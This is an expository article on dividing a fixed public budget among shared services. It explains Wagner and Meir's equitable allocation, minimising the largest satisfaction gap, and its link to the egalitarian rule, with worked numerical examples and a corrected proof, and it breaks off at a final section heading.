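# Equitable and egalitarian division of a public budget: minimising the largest gap in satisfaction

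## What does a group decide when it divides a public budget?

A public budget pays for things that a group's members share, such as schools, parks and bus lines. Members care about these services to different degrees, so each would split the money differently, but the group can carry out only one split. In most cities officials or elected councils choose it. Under participatory budgeting, which began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1988, residents vote on it themselves. There were nearly 1,500 such processes around the world by 2015, according to *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2020).

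Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, in this case which split of the budget a vote should produce. Mechanism design studies how to arrange the vote so that people have good reason to answer honestly. *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (Wagner and Meir, 2023) addresses both questions. (VCG, for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, is a scheme of payments that makes it in people's interest to be honest.) The paper defines one kind of fair split, the *equitable allocation*, which makes the largest difference in satisfaction between any two people as small as possible. It relates this to the better-known egalitarian rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Both definitions require a measure of satisfaction, and there are several possible measures.

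### One split for everyone

Suppose a city has 50 million to spend on education, parks and transport. It must choose an *allocation*, which is a list of shares, one for each service, that add up to the whole budget. The allocation (0.50, 0.32, 0.18) gives 25 million to education, 16 million to parks and 9 million to transport.

The budget here is *divisible*, meaning that any amount can go to any service. In much real participatory budgeting, the ballot instead lists projects with fixed prices, and the city either builds a given playground or doesn't. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey and Maly, 2023) surveys this all-or-nothing case, which has its own difficulties. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a budget of $300 can fund either project A at $300 or projects B and C at $200 and $100, but not part of each. The divisible model suits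 decisions about how much each department gets. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) gives the examples of defence against education in a national budget, and of spending on libraries, parks, gyms and roads. The distinction isn't strict, since cities do sometimes fund part of a project.

"Cake cutting" is the standard name for dividing land, time or anything else that can be split into arbitrary amounts. In cake cutting each person takes a slice home, whereas voting over a budget yields a single outcome that everybody shares, as Suksompong and Teh explain in *Voting in Divisible Settings*, a 2026 survey. Education, parks and transport are treated here as *public goods*, meaning that everyone can benefit from them at once. The usual test of a fair cake division, that nobody would rather have someone else's slice, therefore doesn't apply. A parent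 and a bus commuter in the same city share the same budget of 25, 16 and 9 million, so if one of them does worse out of it, that can only be because they value the services differently. The city also can't compensate the commuter alone, because another million for buses leaves a million less for schools or parks, which affects the parent too.

### The budget model

Number the public goods from 1 to $m$ and write $B$ for the budget. An allocation $x$ gives good $j$ the share $x_j$. No share is negative, the shares add up to one, and spending on good $j$ comes to $x_jB$. The satisfaction of person $i$ is

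$$\Theta_i(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_{ij}\,\theta_j(x_jB).$$

The *benefit function* $\theta_j$ gives the benefit from each level of spending on good $j$. It is the same for everyone and rises with spending at a falling rate, so a city without parks benefits more from the first million spent on them than from the twentieth. People differ only in their *weights* $\alpha_{ij}$, which measure how much person $i$ cares about good $j$. Each person's weights are non-negative and add up to one, and the full list of them is that person's *type*.

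To put numbers in, suppose that benefit is the square root of spending in millions, for all three services. The 25, 16 and 9 million then produce benefits of 5, 4 and 3. A parent with weights 0.5 on education, 0.3 on parks and 0.2 on transport has a satisfaction of

$$0.5\times5+0.3\times4+0.2\times3=4.3.$$

A commuter with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gets 0.5 + 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.5 from the same three benefits. The gap between the two people's totals is 0.8 if both are on the same scale, which is open to dispute.

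Wagner and Meir took this form from Fain and colleagues, who also multiply a personal coefficient by a common function of spending but don't require the coefficients to add up to one. Requiring this makes satisfaction a weighted average of the benefits, so the parent's 4.3 has to fall between 3 and 5, and nobody can count for more by caring intensely about everything. Wagner and Meir's full model also lets residents vote on a tax that enlarges or shrinks the budget, but that part doesn't apply here because $B$ is fixed.

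One difficulty is that someone has to specify the benefit functions. Wagner and Meir admit that these are fairly abstract and that any choice is an approximation. Residents report only their favourite split, and their weights are inferred from it. This is possible because, at a favourite split that funds every good, the last unit of money spent on each good must be worth the same to the resident. The inferred weights depend on the benefit function chosen. For a resident whose favourite split is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the weights are those same numbers if benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, but about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 if it grows with the square root.

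### Why not measure the distance from a voter's ideal?

If residents report a favourite split anyway, it would be simpler to assume that they are less satisfied the further the outcome is from it. Much of the literature does this, usually with the $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute difference in spending on each good.

Wagner and Meir object to the distance view with the example of a parent whose ideal budget is 60% for education, 30% for parks and 10% for public transport, which this parent very rarely uses. Compared with this ideal, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both take a tenth of the budget away from parks, but the first gives it to education and the second to public transport. Each lies at an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.2 from the ideal, so on the distance view the parent is indifferent between them. Wagner and Meir think it reasonable that the parent would strictly prefer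 the extra money to go to the children's schools.

Their model can produce that preference, even though the next unit of money is worth as much in buses as in schools at the parent's ideal split (otherwise the split wouldn't be ideal). An extra tenth of the budget doubles transport spending, so returns there fall off quickly, but it raises education spending by only a sixth. With logarithmic benefits, the extra school money adds $0.6\ln(7/6)$, about 0.092, to the parent's satisfaction, and the extra bus money adds $0.1\ln 2$, about 0.069. A benefit function for education that flattened out soon after 60% could reverse the order. The example is therefore a reason not to treat all deviations alike, but it doesn't establish which benefit function should replace the distance.

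Survey evidence supports this. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, asked Israeli voters for their ideal budget, then showed them pairs of other budgets and asked which in each pair they preferred. They ran 82 polls and kept 1,778 sets of answers that passed attention checks. A voter who judged by $\ell_1$ distance would treat a surplus like an equal shortfall, and a miss on one issue like an equal miss on another. Fewer than 10% of participants came close to doing both.

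That counts against distance, but it doesn't show that Wagner and Meir's model is right. Amster and colleagues tested the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ranks budgets exactly as that model does when benefits are logarithmic. It did better than most of the other formulas they tested, but in its hardest comparison only about a fifth to a quarter of participants followed it consistently. Nearly 90% answered as though moving a budget straight towards their ideal always improved it. That is consistent with both Wagner and Meir's model and plain distance.

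### Two simpler measures

Some of the results on fair budgets use a cruder measure of satisfaction, the share of the budget that goes to goods a voter approves of. Voters only mark each good as liked or disliked, so the ballots are very easy to fill in. Under (0.50, 0.32, 0.18), someone who approves of education and parks has a satisfaction of 0.82. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003), in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences*, used this measure for lotteries over outcomes, which they also interpreted as shares of time. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, also apply it to a city that divides money between a library, a sports centre and a concert hall. They concede that it is less natural there, because it rules out any interaction between the goods. It also has no diminishing returns, so the voter with 0.82 would be just as satisfied if the whole 82% went to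 education and none to parks.

The other measure is *overlap*, which Goel and colleagues define as the part of the budget on which the outcome and the voter's ideal split agree. It is the sum, over all goods, of the smaller of the two shares. If the ideal is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the city adopts (0.50, 0.32, 0.18), the overlap is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9, a 90% match. When both lists of shares add up to one, the $\ell_1$ distance equals two minus twice the overlap (here 0.2), so the two measures always rank outcomes identically, and the parent's objection applies to both. Wagner and Meir still use overlap in *Budget Division Via Continuous Thiele’s Rules* (Thiele's rules are a family of methods for electing committees), for practical reasons. It seems reasonable to ask voters only for a favourite budget, models of this kind tend to be better at discouraging voters from misreporting their preferences,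 and residents can understand a percentage match.

### Three rules and two tests

Once each person's satisfaction is expressed as a number, a rule has to combine the numbers. The *utilitarian rule* maximises their sum, the *egalitarian rule* maximises the lowest, and the *Nash rule* maximises their product. Wagner and Meir show how much the results can differ, using a population in which 70% want the whole budget spent on one thing and 30% on another. Suppose seven of ten residents vote for education and three for transport, and each resident's satisfaction is the share of the budget that goes to their chosen service.

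| Rule | Education / transport | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% / 0% | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash | 70% / 30% | 5.8 | 0.3 | 0.0022 |
| Egalitarian | 50% / 50% | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.0010 |

The utilitarian rule gives the whole budget to education because each percentage point moved there makes seven people more satisfied and three less. The Nash rule leaves no one with zero satisfaction if it can be avoided, since a single zero would make the product of everyone's satisfaction zero. Here it divides the money in proportion to the votes. The egalitarian rule splits the money evenly, whether the groups number seven and three or nine and one.

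The egalitarian rule compares allocations only by their lowest satisfaction, which often leaves ties. For example, if one allocation leaves three residents at 2, 3 and 9 and another leaves them at 2, 5 and 6, the rule ranks the two equally. *Leximin* maximises the lowest satisfaction first, then the second lowest, and so on, so it picks the allocation with 2, 5 and 6. Aziz and colleagues include this refinement in what they call the Egalitarian rule, and some disagreements between papers about that rule's properties arise because the papers use different versions of it.

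An allocation is *Pareto efficient* when no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Fain and colleagues give an example of a split that looks fair but is not Pareto efficient. Two equal camps each put a weight of 3/5 on a project of their own and 2/5 on a project they have in common, and satisfaction is proportional to spending. Splitting the money equally between the camps' own projects gives everyone a satisfaction of 0.3, while spending it all on the common project gives everyone 0.4.

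A rule is *strategyproof* when nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Averaging the ballots is not strategyproof. If one resident wants 80% for education and another wants 40%, the average is 60%, and the first resident can raise it to 70% by claiming to want 100%. Strategyproofness is easy to achieve on its own. Suksompong and Teh point out that a rule that always returns the same split is strategyproof, because it ignores the ballots.

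Whether a rule is strategyproof can also depend on how satisfaction is measured. In knapsack voting, proposed by Goel and colleagues, each resident submits a complete budget and the city funds the dollars that appear in the most ballots. They prove that the method is strategyproof if residents care about overlap, but they prove only a weaker, partial version for benefits that rise at a falling rate. The full guarantee can fail for the parent who rarely uses the buses. If a false ballot moved the outcome from extra bus money to extra school money, the overlap would stay at 0.9, so the parent would gain nothing by that measure but would still prefer the result.

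## When is an allocation equitable, and can equal satisfaction always be reached?

When education, parks and transport give benefits of 5, 4 and 3, the parent is 0.8 points more satisfied than the commuter, but other residents could be further apart. Someone who cares only about education would have a satisfaction of 5, and someone who cares only about transport would have 3. No two people can differ by more than these 2 points, because satisfaction is a weighted average of the benefits. Wagner and Meir can therefore compare services rather than people, and they define a fair split as one that brings the highest and lowest benefits as close together as the budget allows.

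### The definition, and why it works

For a budget $B$, the equitable allocation $\hat e$ is

$$\hat e=\arg\min_{x}\;\max_{j,k}\;\bigl|\theta_j(x_jB)-\theta_k(x_kB)\bigr|.$$

For each possible allocation $x$, the largest difference in benefit between any two goods is the difference between the highest benefit and the lowest. The chosen allocation is the one where this difference is smallest.

The equitable allocation depends only on the benefit functions, since nobody's weights appear in the formula. A city could therefore calculate it before anyone voted, and it would stay the same even if residents changed their opinions.

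Wagner and Meir state, without a formal proof, that $\hat e$ also minimises the largest difference in satisfaction between any two *conceivable voters*. These are all the types that could exist, whether or not anyone in the city has them. The proof is short. Fix an allocation, write $b_j$ for the benefit that good $j$ gives under it, and let $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest of these benefits. A person's weights $\alpha_j$ are non-negative and add up to one, so

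$$b_{\min}=\sum_j\alpha_j b_{\min}\;\le\;\sum_j\alpha_j b_j\;\le\;\sum_j\alpha_j b_{\max}=b_{\max}.$$

The sum in the middle is the person's satisfaction. Everyone's satisfaction therefore lies between $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$, and no two people can differ by more than $b_{\max}-b_{\min}$. A conceivable voter who puts a weight of 1 on the good with the highest benefit differs by exactly that much from one who puts a weight of 1 on the good with the lowest. So at every allocation the largest gap between conceivable voters equals the largest gap between goods, and any allocation that minimises one also minimises the other.

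The argument fails if the weights don't have to add up to one, as in Fain and colleagues' version of the model. If every good gave a benefit of 6, a resident whose weights added up to 2 would have a satisfaction of 12, and a neighbour whose weights added up to 1 would have 6. For a similar reason, Wagner and Meir apply the definition only to the division of the budget and not to the tax that residents vote on in the full model. In that model, each resident also has a weight on money, which can be any positive number. For a given tax, the residents with the highest and lowest weights on money differ most in how much they mind paying it, and no division of the budget can narrow that gap.

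The proposition concerns the worst case among all possible people, and the actual residents may be much closer in satisfaction, as the parent and the commuter are. If the worst-case gap is zero, the gap between actual residents is zero too. This happens when every good gives the same benefit $b$, because each person's satisfaction is a weighted average of these benefits and so equals $b$ whatever the weights. The allocation is then *fully equitable*.

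In the city with 50 million to spend, full equity is easy to achieve. All three services have the same benefit function, the square root of spending, so they give equal benefits only if they get equal amounts of money. Each gets a third of the budget, about 16.7 million, and everyone's satisfaction is 4.08. Compared with the 25, 16 and 9 split, the parent's satisfaction falls from 4.3 and the commuter's rises from 3.5. When the benefit functions are identical, the equitable allocation is always an equal split of the money, as Wagner and Meir note in one of their examples.

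### When some services do more with the money

An equal split no longer gives equal satisfaction when a million brings more benefit in one service than in another. Suppose the budget is 49 million and that spending $X$ million gives a benefit of $\sqrt X$ in education, $2\sqrt X$ in parks and $3\sqrt X$ in transport.

| Spending on education, parks, transport (millions) | Benefits | Largest gap |
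|---|---|---|
| 16.3, 16.3, 16.3 | 4.0, 8.1, 12.1 | 8.1 |
| 36, 9, 4 | 6, 6, 6 | 0 |

To find the second row, call the common benefit $L$. Education needs $L^2$ million to reach it, parks need $L^2/4$ and transport needs $L^2/9$. These amounts must add up to the budget:

$$L^2\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19\right)=\tfrac{49}{36}L^2=49,$$

which gives $L=6$ and spending of 36, 9 and 4 million.

Education gets nearly three quarters of the money because each million spent on it produces the least benefit. Moulin, in *Fair Distribution*, finds the same pattern when a single resource, such as food or medicine, is divided among people who each keep their own share. If people's utility functions differ only by a personal multiplier, equal utility requires larger shares for those with smaller multipliers. The two problems are mathematically the same, with goods in place of people, because the benefit of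 each good depends only on the money spent on it.

The moral argument for equalisation is harder to apply here. Moulin bases it on a principle of compensation, under which a person with an involuntary disadvantage, such as an illness, has a claim to extra resources. A school system has no such claim. The 36 million could compensate only a resident who cares about nothing but education, and the city may have no such resident. The compensation also lowers total satisfaction, since one more million would add about 0.71 to the benefit from transport but only 0.08 to the benefit from education.

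### Finding the common level

The square roots make this example easy to solve by hand. Other benefit functions may not be, but there is a general method, which Moulin illustrates with water. Each service is represented by a vessel, and all the vessels are connected to the same reservoir. The volume of water in a vessel is the money spent on that service, and the height of the water is the benefit. Falling returns make a vessel wider towards the top, so each further centimetre takes more water. Water poured into the reservoir rises to the same height in every vessel it enters. A vessel with a higher base than the others stays dry until the water reaches that height.

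On a computer the same idea becomes a search for the right height, by a method known as bisection:

1. Take one benefit level that the city can certainly afford for every good and one that it certainly can't, and try the level halfway between them.
2. For each good, calculate the spending that would bring it up to the trial level. A good that is already at or above that level with no money costs nothing.
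3. Add up these amounts. If the total is below the budget, the trial level becomes the new lower limit. If the total is above the budget, the trial level becomes the new upper limit.
4. Repeat until the total matches the budget as closely as necessary, and fund each good up to that level.

In the example with 49 million, the level must lie between 0 and 7, because education alone would need the whole budget to reach 7. The halfway level of 3.5 costs 16.7 million, which leaves money unspent, so the search moves up to 5.25, which costs 37.5 million. The next trial, 6.125, costs 51.1 million and exceeds the budget, so the search moves down to 5.6875, which costs 44.0 million. The trials close in on 6, and after twenty halvings the remaining range is narrower than 0.00001.

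The search works because a higher level always costs more, so it doesn't require diminishing returns. In Moulin's example of antibiotics, one pill does nothing and twenty may cure the patient, but equalisation still has a well-defined answer. The benefit does have to change continuously with spending. If a bridge is useless until the city has spent 30 million on it and then gives a benefit of 5, no amount of spending on it will produce a benefit of 3, so the bridge and the other services can't be equalised at that level.

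Network engineers use the same procedure and call it *water-filling*. Radunović and Le Boudec (2002), in *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications*, describe it for data flows that share network links. All the flows speed up together until some link is full. The flows on that link then stay at that speed while the rest keep speeding up. The result is *max-min fair*, meaning that no flow could go faster without slowing another that is already as slow or slower. They prove that there is at most one such outcome, and that one exists under conditions that a divisible budget meets if the benefit functions are continuous and increasing.

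Moulin also states that when there is more to share, nobody's share shrinks. This matters to a city whose budget changes from year to year. Under the equitable allocation, a budget increase never reduces the amount a department receives, although its percentage may fall, just as pouring more water into the vessels can't lower the level in any of them.

The underlying problem is older than participatory budgeting. Katoh (1988), in *An ε-Approximation Scheme for Minimum Variance Resource Allocation Problems*, describes earlier operations research on dividing a fixed resource among activities so that the highest and lowest profits are as close as possible. He credits Zeitlin, and Burt and Harris, with the first algorithm for this problem, which is also called *equipollent* resource allocation. *An Algorithm for the Equipollent Resource Allocation Problem* gives a typical example, the division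 of parliamentary seats among electoral districts. For $n$ activities and $N$ units of the resource, the algorithm in that paper runs in time proportional to $n\log n+n\log(N/n)$, so a tenfold increase in the number of units increases the running time only modestly.

Seats come in whole numbers, which usually rules out exact equality. Similarly, if the city with 49 million could spend it only in blocks of 7 million, the smallest possible gap would be about 2.65 instead of zero. Two allocations would achieve it. With 35, 7 and 7 million, the benefits are 5.9, 5.3 and 7.9, and with 28, 14 and 7 million they are 5.3, 7.5 and 7.9. The highest and lowest benefits are the same in both, but the person who benefits least is the one who cares only about parks in the first allocation and the one who cares only about education in the second. The criterion ranks the two allocations equally.

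### How large a budget does equality need?

Even when the city can spend any amount on any service, full equality may be impossible, because some services may give more benefit than others at zero spending. Let $M$ be the highest benefit that any service gives with no money. The city can't spend less than nothing, so it can't lower that service's benefit below $M$. Full equality therefore requires raising the other services to a common level of at least $M$.

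Write $\theta_j^{-1}(M)$ for the spending at which good $j$ gives a benefit of $M$. Full equality is possible exactly when every good can reach $M$ and

$$B\;\ge\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\theta_j^{-1}(M).$$

The sum is the cost of the lowest common level, so a smaller budget can't achieve equality, but a larger one always can. As the common level rises from $M$, its total cost rises continuously and without limit, so at some level it equals the budget. This remains true if one good has a ceiling that its benefit approaches but never reaches, because the cost of approaching the ceiling grows without bound.

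If all goods start at the same benefit, reaching $M$ costs nothing, so any budget is enough. Wagner and Meir note this and call such cases "not too scarce". Equal starting benefits seem a reasonable assumption for city departments if a service with no funding does nothing for anyone. Their model is more general and requires only that the benefit at zero spending is zero or less. A negative starting benefit would suit a service such as rubbish collection, whose absence does harm.

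When the budget is too small, the bisection method still finds the equitable allocation. The common level is then some $L$ below $M$, and the goods that start above $L$ get no money. The gap is $M-L$, which is the smallest possible. The highest benefit can't be less than $M$, and the lowest can't be more than $L$, because lifting every good above $L$ would cost more than the city has. Moulin deals with the same difficulty in dividing a resource among people. If their possible utility levels don't overlap, there may be no division that makes them equal, so he requires only that anyone who receives something is at the lowest level.

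Suppose two goods have benefits $\ln X$ and $\sqrt X$. With no spending, the second gives a benefit of 0, while the benefit of the first falls without limit as spending on it approaches zero. So $M$ is 0. Reaching this level takes spending of 1 on the first good, since $\ln 1=0$, and none on the second, so the threshold is a budget of 1.

| Budget | Spent on the first good | Spent on the second good | Benefits | Gap |
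|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 and 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| $e+1\approx3.72$ | $e\approx2.72$ | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| $e^5+25\approx173.4$ | $e^5\approx148.4$ | 25 | 5 and 5 | 0 |

With a budget of one half, the first good gets everything, leaving a gap of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. At the threshold the gap closes, but everyone's satisfaction is zero and the second good still gets no money. Above the threshold, both goods receive part of every increase in the budget. The first good's share also changes with the size of the budget, from 73% in the third row to 86% in the fourth. A city would therefore have to recalculate the percentages if its budget grew, and Wagner and Meir accordingly define a separate equitable allocation for each level of tax. In the 36, 9 and 4 example the percentages would stay the same, because all three benefits grow with the square root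 of spending.

Some combinations of benefit functions rule out full equality at any budget. Suppose the first good has a benefit of $-e^{-X}$ and the second again has $\sqrt X$. The first could be flood protection that reduces a danger but never fully removes it. Its benefit starts at −1 and rises towards 0, while the second good's benefit starts at 0. Since the first never reaches $M=0$, it gets the whole budget, however large, leaving a gap of $e^{-B}$.

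With a budget of 49, the equitable allocation yields a benefit of practically zero from the first good and zero from the second. Spending 44 of the 49 on the second good would lower the first benefit only to about −0.007 and raise the second to 6.6. This change isn't equitable, because it would widen the gap from almost nothing to about 6.6. Wagner and Meir's conditions on benefits don't exclude such cases, since these functions satisfy all of them.

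Starting benefits affect the equitable allocation even when full equality is possible, and they can't be inferred from ballots. In the city with 49 million, suppose that having no parks is harmful, so that parks give a benefit of $2\sqrt X-3$ instead of $2\sqrt X$. Each resident's satisfaction falls by three times their weight on parks under every allocation, so their favourite split and their ballot stay the same. But the equitable allocation moves from 36, 9 and 4 million to about 28.5, 17.4 and 3.2 million. Parks get nearly twice as much money purely because of a judgement about how bad it would be to have none. The threshold for full equality is now 2.25 million, the cost of raising the benefit from parks to zero.

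### Legal minimums and maximums

In real budgets, a law may guarantee a department a minimum sum, or a service may be unable to use more than a certain amount. A guaranteed minimum works like a higher starting benefit. If good $j$ must receive at least $\ell_j$, its benefit can't fall below $\theta_j(\ell_j)$, so $M$ becomes the highest benefit that any good gives at its guaranteed minimum. The rest of the threshold calculation stays the same.

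In the 49 million example, guaranteeing transport 4 million or less changes nothing, because transport would get 4 million anyway. A guarantee of 16 million fixes the benefit from transport at 12 or more, and matching that would take 144 million for education and 36 million for parks. Full equality would then need a budget of 196 million, four times what the city has. With only 49 million, the best the city can do is split the remaining 33 million so that education and parks benefit equally. Education gets 26.4 million and parks 6.6 million, their benefits are both about 5.1, and the gap is 6.9. The water-filling method that Radunović and Le Boudec describe covers this case, because it gives each flow the common level or its guaranteed minimum, whichever is higher.

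When full equality is impossible, the best allocation depends on how inequality is measured. Katoh studies the *variance* of the profits, their average squared distance from the mean, as an alternative to the difference between the highest and the lowest. When all benefits can be equal, both measures are zero and lead to the same allocation. With the 16 million guarantee for transport, they lead to different ones, because variance takes account of every service and not only the highest and lowest. The lowest variance comes from spending about 21.9 million on education and 11.1 million on parks, for benefits of 4.7 and 6.7. Compared with the allocation that minimises the largest gap, this brings parks closer to transport but lowers the benefit of education, which was already the lowest, so the largest gap grows from 6.9 to 7.3.

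Unlike a minimum, a maximum makes equality harder to achieve when the budget is large. Suppose education can't absorb more than 25 million, which limits its benefit to 5. Bringing all three services to 5 costs 34 million, so a city with 34 million or less can achieve equality. A city with 49 million can't, because it has to spend the other 15 million on parks and transport, which raises their benefits above education's. The gap is smallest when those two benefits rise together. Parks then get 16.6 million and transport 7.4 million, and both reach a benefit of 8.2, while education stays at 5, leaving a gap of 3.2.

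The city could close this gap by leaving the 15 million unspent, but the definition requires the shares of an allocation to add up to one. By contrast, *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025), which studies a different solution for public goods, sets a maximum for each good and lets total spending fall below the budget. Under that rule, the smallest-gap criterion would be of little use, because a city that spent nothing would have a gap of zero whenever all goods start at the same benefit.

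If some goods have minimums and others have maximums, the method needs only one adjustment. For each trial level, it calculates the spending that would bring each good to that level, then raises that amount to the good's minimum if it is too low or lowers it to the good's maximum if it is too high. As before, it searches for the level at which total spending equals the budget. It always finds an allocation with the smallest possible gap, provided that the budget is at least the sum of the minimums and at most the sum of the maximums.

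There may be more than one equitable allocation. Suppose a city funds libraries as well as parks, transport and education, and that a legal minimum holds transport at the highest benefit while a maximum holds education at the lowest. The gap between these two is then fixed. The city can move money between parks and libraries without changing the gap, as long as the benefits of both stay between those of transport and education, so a range of allocations is equitable.

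## Is the smallest gap the same goal as helping the worst-off?

When the city with 49 million spends 36, 9 and 4 million on education, parks and transport, every conceivable voter has a satisfaction of 6. Any other split of the 49 million gives at least one service less, and a voter who cares only about that service would have a satisfaction below 6. So the split that eliminates the gap in satisfaction also does the most for the worst-off conceivable voter.

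Wagner and Meir state this as a general result. Over all conceivable voters, the equitable allocation is also the one that the egalitarian rule chooses:

$$\hat e=\arg\max_{x}\;\min_{\alpha}\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\,\theta_j(x_jB)=\arg\max_{x}\;\min_{j}\;\theta_j(x_jB).$$

The first minimum runs over every possible list of weights $\alpha$, and the second over the goods. They are equal because nobody can be worse off than someone who cares only about the good with the lowest benefit. The egalitarian rule therefore depends only on the lowest benefit, while the gap also depends on the highest. It isn't obvious that minimising the gap should lead to the same allocation as the egalitarian rule.

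### A faulty step and a full proof

Wagner and Meir's proof depends on the claim that, with a fixed budget, nobody can increase both the lowest benefit and the highest, so raising the lowest always narrows the difference. This is correct for two goods, because extra money for one has to come from the other. With three or more goods, the money can come from a good in the middle, so the lowest and highest benefits can both increase.

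The city with 50 million, where each benefit is the square root of the spending in millions, provides a counterexample. Spending 25, 16 and 9 million on education, parks and transport gives benefits of 5, 4 and 3. Moving 5 million from parks to education and 1 million from parks to transport changes the benefits to 5.48, 3.16 and 3.16. The lowest and highest benefits both rise, but the gap between them grows from 2 to 2.3. The new split is therefore better under the egalitarian rule but worse under the smallest-gap criterion.

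The two criteria can therefore rank a pair of allocations differently, but the same allocation is best under both, which is all the result requires. As before, let $M$ be the highest benefit that any good gives with no money, and let $L$ be the highest level the city can raise the lowest benefit to. Benefits rise continuously with spending.

In an allocation that achieves $L$, every good that gets money has a benefit of exactly $L$. If one had a higher benefit, the city could spread a little of its money over all the others and lift the lowest benefit above $L$, which is impossible by definition. A good that gets no money keeps its starting benefit, which is at most $M$. The highest benefit is therefore at most the larger of $L$ and $M$, so the gap is at most $M-L$, or zero if $M$ is below $L$.

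The highest benefit can't be below $M$, the lowest can't be above $L$, and no gap is less than zero. So no allocation can have a smaller gap than the egalitarian allocation, which is therefore equitable.

It remains to show that no other allocation has an equally small gap. If $M$ is above $L$, a gap of $M-L$ is possible only when the lowest benefit is $L$. If $M$ is at or below $L$, the smallest gap is zero, so all goods share one level. That level can't be above $L$, and a level below $L$ would leave part of the budget unspent. In both cases the lowest benefit is $L$, so the allocation must be the egalitarian one, which raises every good that starts below $L$ to exactly $L$ and spends nothing on the others.

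By the same reasoning, the equitable allocation also makes the best-off conceivable voter as badly off as a full budget permits, though this is not part of either definition. Any way of spending the full 49 million gives some conceivable voter at least 6, and under the equitable allocation nobody has more. This doesn't harm the worst-off, because the money that would have taken someone above 6 instead brings the others up to 6.

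### What the result depends on

The shares must add up to one, so the city has to spend its whole budget. If it could keep some back, then 9 million for education, 2.25 million for parks and 1 million for transport would give everyone a satisfaction of 3 for a quarter of the money. Under the smallest-gap criterion, this would be as good as a satisfaction of 6 for everyone, whereas the egalitarian rule would still favour 6. Requiring the city to spend everything rules this case out but doesn't prevent waste. If three quarters of every department's money went on overpriced contracts, everyone would again have a satisfaction of 3.

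For the two goals to coincide, people also have to get the same benefit from the same service. Suppose that spending $X$ million on parks gives an angler a satisfaction of $3\sqrt X$ and a walker $\sqrt X$. A driver cares only about roads and gets $\sqrt X$ from $X$ million spent on them. Under the egalitarian rule, a city with 10 million spends 5 million on each service. The walker and the driver both get 2.2 and the angler gets 6.7, a gap of 4.5. Spending 1 million on parks and 9 million on roads gives the smallest gap, 2, with the angler and the driver at 3 and the walker at 1. The walker was already one of the two worst-off people and loses more than half of their satisfaction, because the city can lower the angler's satisfaction only by cutting spending on parks, which the walker also uses.

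Legal maximums weaken the result in a milder way. If education can't absorb more than 25 of the 49 million, the lowest benefit can't exceed 5. The plain egalitarian rule then accepts any split of the other 24 million that keeps parks and transport at 5 or more. One such split gives parks 6.25 million and transport 17.75 million, for benefits of 5 and 12.6, and so has a gap of 7.6 instead of the smallest possible 3.2. An allocation with the smallest gap still does as much as possible for the worst-off, but one that does as much as possible for the worst-off may have a much larger gap. (A related theorem links the two goals when housemates divide rooms and rent, under conditions of its own.)

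Finally, every type has to count, or at least the single-minded ones who care about only one service. The proof relies on these extreme weights, though a designer might have reason to rule them out and real residents may include nobody who holds them. As long as each service has a single-minded supporter, moving money from any service to another makes somebody worse off. Every allocation of the full budget is then Pareto efficient, so equality can't be wasteful.

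### Two residents who both lose from equality

Suppose that a budget of 1 goes to education and transport, that both have square-root benefits, and that the city has two residents. Ann cares only about education, so her weights are (1, 0). Ben's weights are (0.8, 0.2). If education gets the share $x$, Ann's satisfaction is $\sqrt x$ and Ben's is $0.8\sqrt x+0.2\sqrt{1-x}$. Ann's lead over Ben is

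$$0.2\left(\sqrt x-\sqrt{1-x}\right),$$

which is zero only when $x$ is one half.

| Education / transport | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 16/17, 1/17 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Ben's favourite split is 16/17 for education and 1/17 for transport, because with square-root benefits the ideal shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, here 0.64 and 0.04. Ann would give transport nothing, but she too is much better off with 16/17 for education than with a half. The equal split is therefore not Pareto efficient. It closes the gap by moving money out of education, which both residents care about most, until education is funded no better than transport.

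The egalitarian rule gives a quite different result when it counts only Ann and Ben. Ben is the less satisfied of the two whenever education gets more than half, and 16/17 is the best he can do, so the rule chooses it. Improving the worst case among conceivable voters reduces Ann's satisfaction by about a quarter and Ben's by about a seventh.

The same problem arises with private goods. In *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality*, Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh (2018) study how to divide indivisible items to minimise the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same. In their opening example, three people hire three cars. The Gini index is zero both when each person gets a car they value at 8 and when each gets their least favourite, which they value at 1. Aleksandrov and colleagues conclude that minimising inequality can't be the only aim, and suggest choosing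 an assignment with high welfare from among the least unequal ones.

That tie-break would pick 6 over 3 for the city with 49 million, but it makes no difference for Ann and Ben, who have only one equal split. Aleksandrov and colleagues give a similar example, in which one person values two items at 1 and 2, and the other values them at 3 and 1. The only equal assignment gives each person the item they value at 1, although swapping the items would give them 2 and 3. There is no limit to how large such a loss can be. In a variant of the example, the equal assignment gives two people 0.01 each when they could have had 0.99 and 1.99.

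### The levelling-down objection

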